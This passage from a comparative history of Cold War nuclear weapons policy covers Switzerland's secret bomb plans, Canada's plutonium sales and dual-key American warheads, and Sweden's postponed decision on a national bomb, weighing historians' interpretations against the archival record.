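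In his secret guidelines of 5 February 1946, *Richtlinien für die Arbeiten der SKA auf militärischem Gebiet*, Kobelt first asked the commission to find out what other countries were doing and to report on the world's uranium deposits, the size and use of atomic bombs, the capacity of foreign plants and methods of defence. In a further clause, quoted in English in the Swiss National Museum's *The Swiss atomic bomb*, he ordered that the commission "shall strive to develop a Swiss bomb or other suitable means of war".

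The Federal Council, the seven-member Swiss government, officially appointed the commission on 8 June 1946 and asked parliament to support nuclear research. Kobelt stressed the military side of the subject in public but stated that Switzerland was not planning nuclear armament. Stussi-Lauterburg calls this "a rather liberal interpretation" of the classified instructions. He defends the statement by arguing that a Swiss bomb was obviously out of reach in 1946 and that admitting the aim would have brought irresistible pressure from abroad. The first point is true, but the statement was still inaccurate, because Kobelt had just ordered scientists to pursue the plan he denied. The second is plausible, but Stussi-Lauterburg gives no example of a government that had threatened such pressure.

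It is unclear how seriously the scientists took the order. The museum describes Scherrer as a key figure in a weapons programme, but Stussi-Lauterburg considers his exact part in the military work an open question because nobody had yet searched the Swiss and foreign archives thoroughly. The commission's money did help the physicist Paul Huber establish nuclear physics research at Basel. A history published by the University of Basel notes that the political purpose behind the funding is barely visible in the university's records. A professor could accept the grant and do good physics without having to decide whether he was working on a bomb.

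### Ten tonnes of uranium and a reactor company

Switzerland had no uranium mine. In April 1946 a member of the commission, Professor Stueckelberg, wrote to King Leopold III of Belgium, who was then in Geneva, asking him to help Switzerland obtain uranium. The Swiss approached China in 1947 and sounded out South Africa. On 18 September 1954 they signed a contract with Belgium for ten tonnes from the Congo, after Britain and the United States had agreed to the sale. A British plant refined the uranium.

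Half of the uranium went to the army. According to *Switzerland's brush with nuclear disaster* (Weibel, 2026), the army stored its share in an Alpine tunnel in case of war. The secret came out in 1958, when a member of parliament, Alfred Schaller, told an illustrated magazine about the ten tonnes and said that some of it was in the care of the powder factory at Wimmis.

The Swiss army's purchase of five tonnes of uranium shows intent more than capability. FOA estimated in 1955 that a reactor programme making three weapons a year would need 45 to 65 tonnes initially and 22 tonnes a year after that. The Swiss purchase would have been about a tenth of the first load. The Swiss also needed the consent of two nuclear powers to buy it, the kind of dependence the Swedes were trying to avoid.

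The other five tonnes went to Reaktor AG. In July 1954 the government had appointed Scherrer, the industrialist Walter Boveri and two officials to negotiate with private companies about building a reactor (Swiss Federal Council, *Bau und Betrieb eines Kernreaktors*, 1954). The following year 125 companies founded Reaktor AG at Würenlingen, near Zurich. They hoped to sell reactors and components around the world, and supporters of the project thought nuclear energy would make Switzerland less dependent on other countries in a war. But by 1959 the state had spent 59 million francs on the project and industry only 18.2 million.

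The army had its own interest in the company's success. In October 1956 Paul Chaudet, who had succeeded Kobelt, wrote to his government colleagues that the great powers had developed military uses first, whereas in Switzerland military use depended closely on civilian progress, so the army wanted a Swiss nuclear industry as soon as possible. Ljunggren had reached a similar conclusion in Sweden eleven years earlier.

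Stussi-Lauterburg infers that work towards a Swiss bomb slackened around 1955. He mentions a campaign that Samuel Chevalier began in December 1954 for a popular vote on halving military spending. Parliament declared the proposal invalid. The inference fits the technical work better than opinion in the government. On 1 December 1955 the finance minister, Hans Streuli, told his colleagues on the government's military committee that tactical nuclear weapons would make Swiss defence much stronger. Officers' associations were making the same argument.

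The Soviet army crushed the Hungarian uprising in November 1956, and in March 1957 the Swiss Chief of the General Staff, Louis de Montmollin, convened a new secret commission on acquiring nuclear weapons. The director of Reaktor AG was a member. According to Cerutti, the government declared itself in favour of nuclear weapons in July 1958 mainly to end a public quarrel over them, before it had examined the commission's report.

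### How the two programmes compared

| | Sweden | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists | 54 researchers on nuclear weapons by mid-1946, half of them outside FOA | University physicists, some with grants from the Study Commission |
| Uranium | Large deposits of poor ore; extraction still experimental in 1953 | No mine; ten tonnes bought in 1954 |
| Industry | State-controlled company from 1947; first reactor in 1954 | Private company from 1955; Swiss-built reactor in 1960 |
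| Money | 250 million kronor, FOA's 1955 estimate of the investment for three weapons a year | 77 million francs spent on the reactor project by 1959 |

The Swiss National Museum attributes the failure of the Swiss plans to a lack of uranium, backward technology, too few qualified scientists and too little money. Lack of money is the least convincing of these reasons. Switzerland spent 77 million francs, about 90 million kronor at the exchange rates of the time, which was more than a third of what FOA thought a small weapons programme would cost to build. But it spent the money late, and on a reactor that its companies wanted for commercial reasons.

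The organisation of the research probably mattered more. FOA was a permanent institute with its own staff, and the armed forces could keep asking it the same question. It answered in 1948, 1953 and 1955, correcting its earlier figures each time. Switzerland had a commission of professors who had their own research to do. The Swiss army did not get a comparable study until the group Montmollin convened in 1957 finished its work. Streuli advised Chaudet to consult the Swedes because their research was further ahead.

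The comparison also suggests that formal orders to build a bomb are a poor guide to a country's ability to build one. Switzerland had a written instruction in 1946 to develop a bomb but made little progress. Sweden had no such instruction but had a costed plan by 1955. Canada had a large reactor running from 1947, though nobody in its government is known to have asked for a bomb.

### What neutrality meant to the officers

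A neutral state has no ally obliged to defend it, and the international law of neutrality requires it to stop countries at war from using its territory. Swedish and Swiss officers saw these two conditions together as a reason to acquire the strongest weapons available.

In 1954 Sweden's Supreme Commander, Nils Swedlund, argued that the country needed nuclear weapons to defend its non-alignment. He wanted them mainly for use against an invasion, but also to deter one. Jan Rydberg, a chemist at FOA, had written in 1953 that even a small number of light weapons would make an attack on Sweden far more difficult. Both men wanted to make Sweden hard enough to conquer that an attacker would leave it alone, without trying to match the Soviet Union.

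The Swiss commission of 1957 wrote that if NATO and the Soviet Union both had nuclear weapons and Switzerland did not, the country would be "a military vacuum" in the middle of Europe. It argued that an attacker from the east would look for the weakest place to break through and would use everything it had there, including nuclear weapons.

According to Cerutti, Rudolf Bindschedler, the foreign ministry's chief lawyer and a member of the commission, added the legal case. He saw no legal difference between nuclear weapons and other modern arms. A neutral state had the right to acquire them, and even the duty to do so if they were the only effective means of protecting its territory. His conclusion depends on that condition, a military question that a lawyer could not settle. The officers had not settled it either, because an attacker might have more reason to use nuclear weapons against a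 small country that had its own.

Neutrality also made the bomb harder to build. Unlike Canada, Sweden and Switzerland had no ally to lend them materials, so they had to buy what they could from suppliers who were free to refuse.

They would also have had to fight on their own ground. Most of the planners had in mind tactical weapons for stopping an invader at or inside the border, among the people the army was defending. At a meeting of the Swiss defence commission in November 1957, Montmollin said the army would in some cases have to use nuclear weapons even if Swiss civilians suffered considerable harm.

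## Canada, 1947–1984: plutonium for American weapons and American warheads for Canadian forces

Like the Swedish and Swiss officers, Canada worried that part of any nuclear war would probably be fought over its own territory, because Soviet bombers would cross it on their way to American cities. But it had an ally with nuclear weapons. Over the next four decades, Canada sold the United States uranium and plutonium for bombs, let American bombers carry the bombs across its territory, and trained its own forces to fire American warheads.

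### Uranium and plutonium for the American arsenal

Military demand kept Canada's uranium mines busy after 1945. According to the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, Elliot Lake in Ontario eventually had more than a dozen mines, and others opened around Bancroft and at Uranium City in northern Saskatchewan. The plant at Trail kept selling heavy water until 1956. By 1959 the American military needed less uranium, and the boom faded.

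Chalk River turned mainly to medical and industrial work after the war, but its NRX reactor still made plutonium, and a laboratory there extracted some of it from used fuel until 1954. Between 1959 and 1964 Canada sent used fuel containing about 252 kilograms of plutonium to the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, where the Americans processed the fuel and mixed the plutonium into their weapons programme's stocks.

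The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough to make a bomb. By that measure, Canada sold enough for about thirty bombs. This added little to the American stockpile, since the United States made more than 100 tonnes of plutonium during the Cold War, but it was a great deal for a country without a bomb. Sweden's FOA, for example, was seeking ten grams in 1957.

### American bombs in Canada

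American bombs arrived in Canada well before any Canadian unit could use them. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Canada and Nuclear Weapons* reports that in the summer of 1950 the United States sent between 11 and 15 atomic bombs and 43 bombers to Goose Bay in Labrador. The two governments kept this secret from the Canadian public. They also covered up two accidents that year, in which American crews dropped bombs after their planes' engines began to fail. One bomb fell off British Columbia and the other over the St Lawrence. The conventional explosives in both bombs went off, and the second explosion scattered about 45 kilograms of uranium. A nuclear explosion was unlikely, because American policy was to store the plutonium cores elsewhere.

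From 1950 to 1959, Ottawa regularly cleared American bombers to cross Canada with nuclear weapons or components on board, according to Canada Declassified's *None the WISER*. *Canada Has a Nuclear History, Too, Eh?*, by the historians Colbourn and Sayle, adds that because the bombers depended on Canadian territory, Canadian officials secured regular consultations with the Americans on nuclear matters long before NATO had any such arrangement.

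### Diefenbaker buys the missiles but not the warheads

John Diefenbaker, a Progressive Conservative, became prime minister in June 1957. That year he agreed to put Canadian and American air defences under a joint command, NORAD. The Diefenbaker Canada Centre's *The Nuclear Question in Canada* notes that he did so without consulting his Cabinet or its defence committee.

The agreement required modern weapons. In February 1959 the government cancelled the Avro Arrow, an expensive Canadian interceptor, and relied on American equipment instead. It took the Bomarc, an anti-aircraft missile with a range of about 700 kilometres and no conventional warhead, and later bought 66 Voodoo interceptors, which could fire a nuclear rocket called the Genie. For its forces in Europe it chose the Honest John, a short-range army rocket, and the Starfighter, a jet that would carry nuclear bombs. In January 1963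 *Canada May Reject Warheads* (Press, 1963) put the cost of the Bomarcs and Voodoos at 235 million dollars.

On 20 February 1959 Diefenbaker told the House of Commons that Canada would not produce nuclear weapons, a clearer renunciation than anything Howe said in 1946. According to a secret draft of the statement, published by the Diefenbaker Canada Centre, Canadian scientists were "quite capable of making them" and Canada wanted to limit the number of governments with nuclear weapons of their own. Yet in the same speech he reluctantly admitted a need for defensive nuclear weapons and said he was discussing American warheads with Washington.

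American law required the United States to own the warheads and the president to authorise their use. Diefenbaker promised that Canadian forces would also need his government's consent to fire them, and he called this joint control. The Liberal Paul Hellyer said it amounted to deciding whether to use "uncle's car" once uncle had handed over the key. In January 1960 the Liberal leader, Lester Pearson, said that any warheads released to Canadian forces should belong to Canada and be under Canadian authority alone. Of the statements that officials collected for Diefenbaker in November 1960, Pearson's comes closest to requesting a Canadian nuclear force. By August 1960 he wanted Canada out of the Bomarc programme altogether.

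The Cabinet was divided over the warheads. Howard Green, who became foreign minister in 1959, was campaigning for disarmament and thought it incompatible with accepting them. Douglas Harkness, the defence minister from 1960, wanted them. In January 1961 an adviser urged Diefenbaker to accept them, and warned that if he waited until after an election people would say he had risked the country's security for votes. The adviser also doubted that Canada would need to be "in this nuclear business indefinitely", because long-range missiles would soon matter more than bombers.

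Diefenbaker kept putting the decision off. President Kennedy raised the matter in Ottawa in May 1961 and again by letter in August. In February 1962 the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Canada to the Department of State* reported that the government was still procrastinating and that Green opposed "dirtying Canadian hands" with the weapons under any circumstances. According to Time's *Canada Nuclear Impasse*, Diefenbaker's answer that year was to leave the missiles unarmed and fit the warheads only if war came. Campaigning for re-election in May, he said in a speech quoted in the Press' *'No Nuclear Weapons'* (1962) that he would not allow "the extension of the nuclear family into Canada" while he was pursuing disarmament. He stayed in office after the June election but lost his majority.

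### The crisis of 1962–63

In October 1962 the Cuban missile crisis exposed the weakness of arming the missiles only when war came. Canada had five Voodoo squadrons and two Bomarc squadrons assigned to NORAD, but the military historian Maloney (2014) explains in *The Missing Essential Part* that it had no formal agreement for supplying them with warheads. The crisis finally led Diefenbaker to negotiate seriously.

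Stevenson's *Nuclear Secrets and Interpretations of the Diefenbaker Government's Demise, 1962-63* reconstructs the talks from files that had been closed for nearly fifty years. The negotiators first considered keeping the warheads on transport aircraft at American bases, or sending the Voodoos south to collect them, but both plans would have been too slow and expensive. They then turned to a "missing part" plan, under which the United States would store the warheads in Canada without one essential component and fly that component in during an alert. In early December they estimated that the Bomarcs could be ready in under three hours and the Voodoos' rockets in one to four.

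This would have let Diefenbaker say that there were no complete nuclear weapons in Canada. The Canadian negotiators thought it could work. Senior officials in Washington thought it too "contrived" to be a serious defence, and reasonably objected that bombers might arrive before the parts did. But the Kennedy administration also avoided reopening the talks because it hoped an election would remove Diefenbaker.

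In early January 1963 the retiring NATO commander, Lauris Norstad, said publicly that Canada was failing to meet its commitments. Pearson then reversed his position. He still disliked the role Canada had taken on, but he said a Liberal government would honour the commitment until it could negotiate a different one. Green thought the reversal would help the Conservatives, and wrote to his family that he could not understand why Pearson "didn't sit tight and let us stew".

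On 25 January Diefenbaker revealed the secret talks in the House of Commons. The State Department contradicted him in a press release on 30 January. The release said Canada had not proposed any arrangement "sufficiently practical" to contribute effectively to North American defence, according to *N. American Defence Row*, a news-agency report in Papers Past. Harkness resigned, and on 5 February the government lost a vote of no confidence. The Liberals won the April election without a majority.

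Stevenson argues that Washington was trying to bring Diefenbaker down. His best evidence is a note to Kennedy of 21 January, in which an official, Lawrence Legere, recommended making no concessions because refusing was easy to justify militarily and could add to Diefenbaker's difficulties before an election. The note shows that the White House saw a political advantage in refusing, but not that the Americans caused the collapse, since the Cabinet had been split for years and Diefenbaker had disclosed the talks himself. Stevenson is more convincing when he says that earlier historians relied too heavily on a memoir Harkness wrote that summer to explain his side.

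An American administration had therefore openly pressed Canada to accept nuclear weapons while trying to stop other countries from building them. Washington saw the two policies as compatible because it would keep ownership of the warheads.

### Who controlled the warheads

Pearson signed an agreement with the United States on 16 August 1963. Under its main terms, as reported in *Canada's H-Bombs* (*The Press*, 1963), the Americans would keep custody of the warheads, and both governments had to agree before anyone fired them. Pearson defended it much as Diefenbaker had defended joint control, by saying that it gave no additional government nuclear weapons of its own. If Canada changed its mind, he said, "we would write another Note". President Johnson authorised the shipments on 30 December, and the first Bomarc warheads reached North Bay, Ontario, the next day.

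Jones (2026), in *Canadian Defence*, calls these "dual key" arrangements. Canadian troops guarded the American weapons on Canadian bases and trained to use them, but could not use them unless both governments released them. This gave Canada a veto over its own forces' use of the warheads, but not a deterrent it could use alone.

| System | Purpose | Number | With nuclear warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
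| Bomarc missile | Destroying bombers approaching over Canada | 56 missiles | 1964–1972 |
| Genie rocket, on the Voodoo | Destroying bombers approaching over Canada | Disputed; Canada first planned to buy 330 | 1965–1984 |
| Honest John rocket | Supporting the army in West Germany | 16 warheads | 1964–1970 |
| Bombs on the Starfighter | Air strikes from bases in Europe | 90–210 bombs | 1964–1972 |

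Most of these figures come from The Canadian Encyclopedia, and the numbers for the Genies and the bombs are uncertain because the governments kept them secret. Not counting the Genies, Canadian forces probably had access to more than 160 warheads. The minimal weapons programme that the CIA described, at one or two bombs a year, would have needed at least 80 years to make that many.

Jones writes that all these weapons were meant to stop attacking forces, not to strike the Soviet Union itself. This fits the Bomarcs and Genies but is harder to apply to the Starfighter, whose largest bomb may have been almost a hundred times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

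### Withdrawal, 1969–1984

Pierre Trudeau succeeded Pearson in April 1968. As a law professor in 1963, he had sharply criticised Pearson for accepting the warheads, according to a 1984 article reprinted as The Regimental Rogue's *Canada's Last Nukes 1984*. In 1969 his government announced that Canadian forces would give up nuclear weapons. The army lost its Honest Johns in 1970, and by 1972 the Starfighters had changed to conventional weapons. The Bomarc warheads left North Bay between 4 and 17 April 1972, according to the Canadian Civil Defence Museum's *Canada's Bomarc Missiles*.

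The Genies remained until 1984, when the CF-18 fighter was replacing the Voodoo. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Bomarc Missile Crisis* states that all American nuclear weapons had left Canada by 1972, but this leaves out the Genies. The Nuclear Threat Initiative dates the end of Canada's nuclear role in Europe to 1984, apparently confusing it with the air-defence role at home.

Canada signed the NPT on 23 July 1968 and ratified it in January 1969. The regulator gives 1970 as the signature date, but that is the year the treaty took effect. Canada kept the Genies for 15 years after joining the treaty as a non-nuclear-weapon state. NATO governments argue that such arrangements are lawful because the country that owns the warheads keeps control of them, an argument Jones considers "a bit of a stretch". In 1982, while the Genies were still in the country, Canadian diplomats' talking points included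 the line that Canada was "not now and never has been a nuclear power".

Canada chose to end its forces' nuclear role, and no ally forced it to. The Canadian Encyclopedia calls it the first nation to give up its nuclear weapons voluntarily, but the weapons had always belonged to the United States, and Canada kept American protection after returning them. South Africa gave up considerably more when it later dismantled bombs it had built itself.

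### The 1965 export rule and India's test

In 1965 Pearson's government decided that Canada would export uranium and other nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. By then American demand had been falling for years and the plutonium shipments had ended, so the rule cost Canada less than it would have in the 1950s. Canada still had to turn away a buyer. In July 1966 a Canadian minister, Judy LaMarsh, said that France had tried to buy uranium and that Canada would not sell it for weapons, according to Papers Past's *Refusal by Canada*. She thought the French had eventually found some in Africa or elsewhere, and France went on making bombs without Canadian uranium.

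The rule also depended on what buyers did with Canadian technology. In 1956 Canada agreed to give India a research reactor as development aid. Canadian engineers based the design on NRX, and the reactor began operating near Bombay in 1960. India promised to use it only for peaceful purposes, but Canada obtained no right to inspect it. This was the reactor that the CIA assessed in 1963.

On 18 May 1974 India set off a nuclear device made with plutonium from that reactor and called it a peaceful explosion. In 1971 Trudeau had warned the Indian prime minister, Indira Gandhi, that Canada would reconsider its cooperation if India used Canadian equipment or material for an explosive. India did not accept that a peaceful test broke its promise. The NPT treats any nuclear explosive the same as a weapon, but India had refused to join.

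India had capable scientists and its own uranium, so it might have built a similar reactor without Canada, but that would probably have taken years longer. Canadian help gave India a working source of fissile material by 1960, and India built the separation plant itself.

Canada suspended nuclear cooperation with India within days of the 1974 Indian test and ended it in 1976. That year it also began requiring new customers without nuclear weapons to join the NPT or accept equivalent inspection of their whole nuclear programme. Sisto records that in 1975 Canada and six other major suppliers, including the Soviet Union, met in London to agree on common rules for nuclear exports.

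Any reactor fuelled with natural uranium makes plutonium, so The Canadian Encyclopedia goes too far in saying that Canadian reactors have since been designed so that they cannot be used to make nuclear weapons. Canada went on to sell heavy-water reactors to Argentina and South Korea, and relied on inspectors to check what happened to the used fuel.

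## Sweden, 1954–1972: a decision postponed until it was no longer wanted

Unlike the Canadian debate over American warheads, the Swedish debate was about whether the country should build its own. Until 1954 only a small circle of ministers, officers and scientists had discussed a Swedish bomb. That year Swedlund, the Supreme Commander, publicly called for one, and the parties had to take positions.

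By 1955 the Conservatives wanted nuclear weapons. The Liberals were inclined to agree but would not commit, and the Centre Party was undecided. The Social Democrats, who led the government, were split. Some leaders favoured the bomb, others opposed it, and a pacifist wing opposed any growth in the armed forces. That wing included the party's women's federation, whose chair, Inga Thorsson, sat on the party's board and led the campaign against a Swedish bomb.

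The foreign minister, Östen Undén, was also against it. He argued that Swedish nuclear weapons might provoke the Soviet Union into a preventive nuclear attack, according to *スウェーデンと原爆* (Jonter 2020, in Japanese). Swedlund expected the weapons to make an attack less likely.

### Erlander's formula, 1956

Tage Erlander, prime minister since 1946, had at first favoured a Swedish bomb. He knew more about the subject than most heads of government. He had studied physics at university, and his college friend Torsten Gustafson, by then a physics professor at Lund, advised him on nuclear matters. In his memoirs Erlander described reading scientific papers and talking to the physicists Niels Bohr and Patrick Blackett. He hoped to settle the question inside his own party before negotiating with the Liberals and Conservatives, but the Conservatives were already pressing for the bomb in public.

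The government held its first meeting on nuclear weapons in November 1955, ten years after FOA, the defence research institute, began its work. In February 1956 Erlander took a proposal to the Social Democratic board. He argued that Sweden could put off the decision because the government did not yet know enough about the technical requirements. The United States and the Soviet Union were also negotiating disarmament, and a Swedish decision to build the bomb would complicate the talks and probably encourage other countries to follow.

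The first reason was the weaker of the two. FOA had reported three months earlier that Sweden could make a weapon once it had the plutonium, and waiting would help it get plutonium only if the civilian reactors arrived on schedule.

Both sides could accept the proposal because it gave opponents time to campaign and work for disarmament, and let supporters carry on with technical preparations. After a heated meeting the board agreed to wait until 1958. Thorsson announced that her federation would oppose the bomb publicly, and she and another member, the cabinet minister Ulla Lindström, left in protest. This was the start of "freedom of action", the policy of neither building nor renouncing the bomb while research went on.

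### Two programmes, 1958

In May 1957 Swedlund, who wanted a fuller plan ready for the politicians, ordered FOA to make another study by August. AB Atomenergi, the state-controlled nuclear company, contributed a report on reactors in January 1958. It advised building a reactor solely to make plutonium for weapons, because one that also produced energy would be more complicated and less economical. This undercut the idea behind Swedish plans since 1945, that a civilian programme could supply a bomb almost as a by-product. The planners kept to it anyway, perhaps because a reactor with no civilian purpose would have needed a decision that nobody was ready to take.

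In July 1958 FOA finished plans for two research programmes, a "device programme" for parliament to choose if it wanted nuclear weapons and a "protection programme" if it did not. Under the device programme, Sweden would have its first ten kilograms of plutonium in 1965 and a prototype weapon in 1966 if parliament approved it by July 1959. The protection programme was supposed to teach the armed forces and civil defence what an enemy's nuclear weapons could do and how to withstand them.

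| | Device programme | Protection programme |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 395 | 283 |
| Cost | About 120 million kronor | About 100 million kronor |
| Plutonium | Weapons-grade | Some, but not weapons-grade |

The two programmes were more similar than their names suggest. By FOA's figures, if parliament rejected the bomb, it would still fund about five-sixths of the research budget and keep more than two-thirds of the staff.

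The government recommended the protection programme, saying it was too early for a final decision, and parliament approved it the same month. The Liberals and the Centre Party agreed with the government. The Conservative leader, Jarl Hjalmarson, said he wanted tactical nuclear weapons but would not demand a decision yet. In its bill the government ruled out "research aimed directly at the design of atomic weapons" unless parliament decided otherwise, but it did not say where research into protection ended and research into design began.

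### The party committee, 1958–59

Undén wrote in his diary in December 1957 that Erlander, the prime minister, had once wanted tactical nuclear weapons for the Swedish forces but was now almost opposed to them. Erlander did not say this in public, or even to the rest of his party's leadership. His priority was an agreement that the Social Democrats, the Liberals and the Centre Party could all support.

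At the end of 1958 Prime Minister Tage Erlander set up and chaired a party committee, appointing both supporters and opponents of the bomb. Its secretary was Olof Palme, who would succeed him as prime minister in 1969. Palme found the compromise, a wider programme of protection research that would postpone the decision into the 1960s, when international events might settle the matter.

The committee reported in December 1959. It thought that Sweden could wait until at least the mid-1960s to see whether it could be safe without nuclear weapons, and that parliament need not consider design research before 1963. The members admitted that they could not draw a clear line between protection research and design research, and wanted the government to issue guidelines and rule on doubtful cases. But they said that no research should aim directly at making weapons.

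Within days the Liberals and the Centre Party took similar positions, leaving the Conservatives as the only party on Swedlund's side. Jonter rightly regards the agreement as a turning point. No party had renounced the bomb, but a majority in favour of it would now have required at least one party to abandon a compromise it had just endorsed.

### What FOA did under the name of protection

FOA could not easily follow its instructions. Parliament had limited it to protection research, but Sweden's freedom of action would mean little unless the country could move quickly if it changed its mind. In September 1959, before the committee had reported, FOA asked AB Atomenergi to study how Sweden could produce weapons-grade plutonium with its own uranium and with heavy water that no foreign supplier could inspect. FOA also asked for an extra 5.6 million kronor to gather the information needed to design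 a weapon.

The defence minister, Sven Andersson, refused the money because the request conflicted with the 1958 decision. He agreed, however, that the rules were too narrow, and in May 1960 the government issued a directive that let FOA study the effects of different nuclear weapons and the conditions for using them in combat. The directive still barred research aimed at producing technical and economic information for making or testing the weapons.

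During the spring and summer of 1960 AB Atomenergi delivered its reports, including a detailed study of a Swedish plutonium factory with costs and staffing. Whether this work broke the rules became part of the dispute over the whole programme. Forssberg, in his 1987 inquiry, concluded that FOA had always stayed within its limits. Jonter disagrees, and he has the better case on this point, because researchers who want to protect a population need to know the effects of a nuclear weapon but hardly the cost of a plutonium factory. Anders Fröman, a former FOA researcher who helped Jonter to get the files declassified, did not accept Jonter's conclusions about protection research.

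FOA could argue that the Supreme Commander was not bound by the directive and needed the information for his own studies. Jonter accepts this up to a point, but asks what purpose the directive served if FOA could escape it by working for someone else. From the 1962/63 budget year, the government stopped including the prohibition in its instructions to FOA. Jonter suspects that ministers knew what FOA was doing and did not want to ask parliament for wider powers, because opposition to the bomb was growing and parliament would probably have refused.

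Larsson's charge that a small circle deceived parliament is harder to support. Parliament had never forbidden all preparation, and its standing committee on defence could see the secret papers. Most members did not look into the matter.

The research did contribute to a real weapons plan. In February 1962 the Supreme Commander's nuclear device group recommended that Sweden acquire 100 tactical weapons if the world failed to agree on a ban. If governments did agree on one, the group wanted Sweden to stop its preparations and destroy the plants. It rejected buying weapons abroad because that would seriously limit Sweden's non-alignment.

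### The campaign against the bomb

Opponents used the time Erlander had given them to campaign. Thorsson organised meetings around the country and in 1959 published a book titled, in English, *No! to Swedish Atomic Weapons*. In 1958, 21 well-known authors, academics and church leaders signed a petition that led to the Action Group Against a Swedish Atomic Bomb (AMSA, from its Swedish initials). AMSA sent prominent academics and cultural figures to speak at meetings and debates. It recruited across a fairly broad political range but barred communists from speaking for it or holding prominent positions, so that the press and its opponents could not discredit it as a communist front. Trade unions, churches, temperance societies and peace groups also publicly opposed the bomb. Between 1954 and 1959 Swedish newspapers and magazines published nearly 3,000 articles on the subject.

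In a 1957 poll, 40 per cent of Swedes supported a Swedish bomb, 36 per cent opposed it and 24 per cent were unsure. By 1965 only 17 per cent supported it, 69 per cent opposed it and 14 per cent were unsure. A 1967 poll found 19 per cent in favour and 73 per cent against.

These polls show a large change, but they are too far apart to show when it happened. Public opinion cannot explain why Erlander first began to doubt, because he confided in Undén in a year when more Swedes supported the bomb than opposed it. The pressure he felt then came from inside his own party, whose women's federation was campaigning against an option he had asked the party to leave open. Public opinion later made it harder to go back, because by 1965 a government that wanted the bomb would have had to persuade a country in which opponents outnumbered supporters four to one.

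Postponement also helped the bomb's opponents more than its supporters. Campaigners could change people's minds in a few years, but Swedish engineers needed longer to supply plutonium, and their civilian reactors were running late. Jonter concludes more generally that making a bomb takes long enough for opponents in an open, democratic country to organise. That fits Sweden well, but Britain and France were also democracies, and both built the bomb.

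### The armed forces lose interest

In the 1950s the Swedish military command almost unanimously wanted nuclear weapons. That consensus broke down in the early 1960s, partly because American strategy changed. Under the doctrine of massive retaliation, the United States would have answered a Soviet attack with large-scale nuclear strikes from the start of a war. The Kennedy administration moved towards a doctrine that gave conventional forces a larger role. Swedish planners began to think that an enemy would use nuclear weapons on a smaller scale, if at all, which made Sweden's conventional forces more important.

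The services were also divided over money. The army and navy feared that they would lose funds, because they expected most of the nuclear budget to go to the air force, whose aircraft would carry the bombs. The air force had doubts too, because paying for nuclear weapons might have forced it to buy fewer of the costly new fighters it was developing, or to give up the project.

The nuclear device group had tried to answer this objection. It estimated that 100 weapons would cost between 1,115 million and 1,988 million kronor (roughly $215 million to $385 million at the exchange rate of the time), depending on the reactor and the means of delivery. Spread over ten years from 1965, the programme would take about 5 per cent of the defence budget, or 2.7 per cent if Sweden started a little earlier and finished around 1980. The group concluded that Sweden could afford the bomb without serious cuts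 to other weapons.

The services do not seem to have believed it. In 1955 FOA had estimated that a much smaller programme would need an investment of 250 million kronor, so the services had reason to expect the figure to keep rising. Even 5 per cent was a large amount for a service that expected to pay more than its share.

### American leverage

The United States had cooperated with Sweden on nuclear research since the late 1940s, though never on equal terms, and it gained influence over Swedish plans in several steps.

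The first involved conventional weapons. In the second half of the 1950s, the United States let Sweden buy American missile systems and make them under licence. Sweden was outside NATO and needed the technology for its conventional defence. American officials told the Swedes, mostly informally, what they could and could not do if they wanted the cooperation to continue. A Swedish government that went ahead with the bomb would therefore have risked losing access to the missiles.

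Uranium gave the United States a second source of leverage over Sweden, even though Sweden had chosen natural uranium and heavy water to avoid such dependence. At the end of the 1950s, the United States cut the price of enriched uranium, on condition that buyers did not use it for nuclear weapons. Light-water reactors, which needed enriched uranium, became much cheaper to run, and Swedish industry lost interest in paying for independence from American fuel.

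This directly affected the weapons plans. Ågesta, one of Sweden's two large heavy-water reactors, south of Stockholm, would have made too little plutonium for the programme that the nuclear device group wanted, so the group relied on Marviken, a larger one planned near Norrköping. Soon afterwards, the Chief of the Defence Staff held a meeting where it emerged that Marviken would probably start with enriched uranium to save money. American inspectors would then have the right to check the reactor, and the armed forces could not use it. Sweden might have switched to natural uranium later, but that would have caused delay and expense, and the planners noted that they could hardly have hidden the switch.

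Swedish scientists suspected that the low price was a deliberate tactic. In January 1963 Jan Rydberg, the FOA chemist who had argued for a Swedish weapon ten years before, asked Glenn Seaborg, head of the American Atomic Energy Commission, about this. Seaborg denied any political motive. He said he found it hard to see why Sweden wanted natural uranium when enriched uranium was so cheap, and asked whether the Swedes were planning to make weapons. Rydberg told him that Sweden had no weapons programme, but that protection research would produce useful knowledge if it ever decided to have one. Seaborg answered that the United States took an extremely negative view of that prospect.

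In 2001 Jonter wrote that the Americans had "presumably" cut the price as part of their policy against new nuclear states, and by 2019 he was stating this as fact. The cut would have reduced Sweden's freedom of action whatever the motive, because it removed the economic case for the kind of reactor a weapons programme needed. Sweden could still have built a special reactor to make plutonium, but that would have meant openly starting a weapons programme, which no government had been willing to do since 1954.

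The third step was a formal policy, the National Security Council's *Statement of U.S. Policy Toward Scandinavia (Denmark, Norway and Sweden)*, adopted in April 1960. It observed that people throughout the world saw the Scandinavian countries as prime examples of Western democracy. Washington feared that if a peaceful democracy with that reputation built a bomb, many other countries would feel free to do so. From 1960 the United States firmly opposed a Swedish bomb. American officials preferred Sweden to spend its money on modern conventional forces, which would serve the West better.

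The 1960 paper also called for the United States to be ready to help defend Sweden, through NATO or the United Nations, if the Soviet bloc attacked only Sweden. The passage did not mention nuclear weapons, and Jonter found no evidence that Washington ever told the Swedish government about this policy.

Swedish commanders nevertheless came to believe that the American nuclear umbrella covered them. Cole, in *Sweden Without the Bomb*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, found this logic astonishing, since it allowed a country outside NATO to enjoy nuclear deterrence by assuming that NATO would provide it. The assumption is less strange given that the two countries' military commands secretly worked on common defence plans and technical cooperation during the 1960s, and that most Swedish war plans after 1960 relied on American help. This cooperation gave the officers evidence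 of American interest in defending Sweden, though no promise. The belief made it easier for the commanders to give up the bomb, and for the Conservatives to follow.

According to a review in the journal Connections, Jonter's 2016 book mainly criticises Sweden's original strategy of building the bomb into the civilian energy programme, which made the project dependent on American technology and slow enough for opposition to form. This explains well why the plan stalled, but explains less about why the politicians turned against it. Undén had opposed the bomb from the start of the public debate, Erlander had doubts by 1957, and three parties had agreed to wait by the end of 1959, all before Washington adopted its firm policy. American leverage did more to keep Sweden from reversing course in the 1960s than to set that course.

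### Disarmament as an alternative

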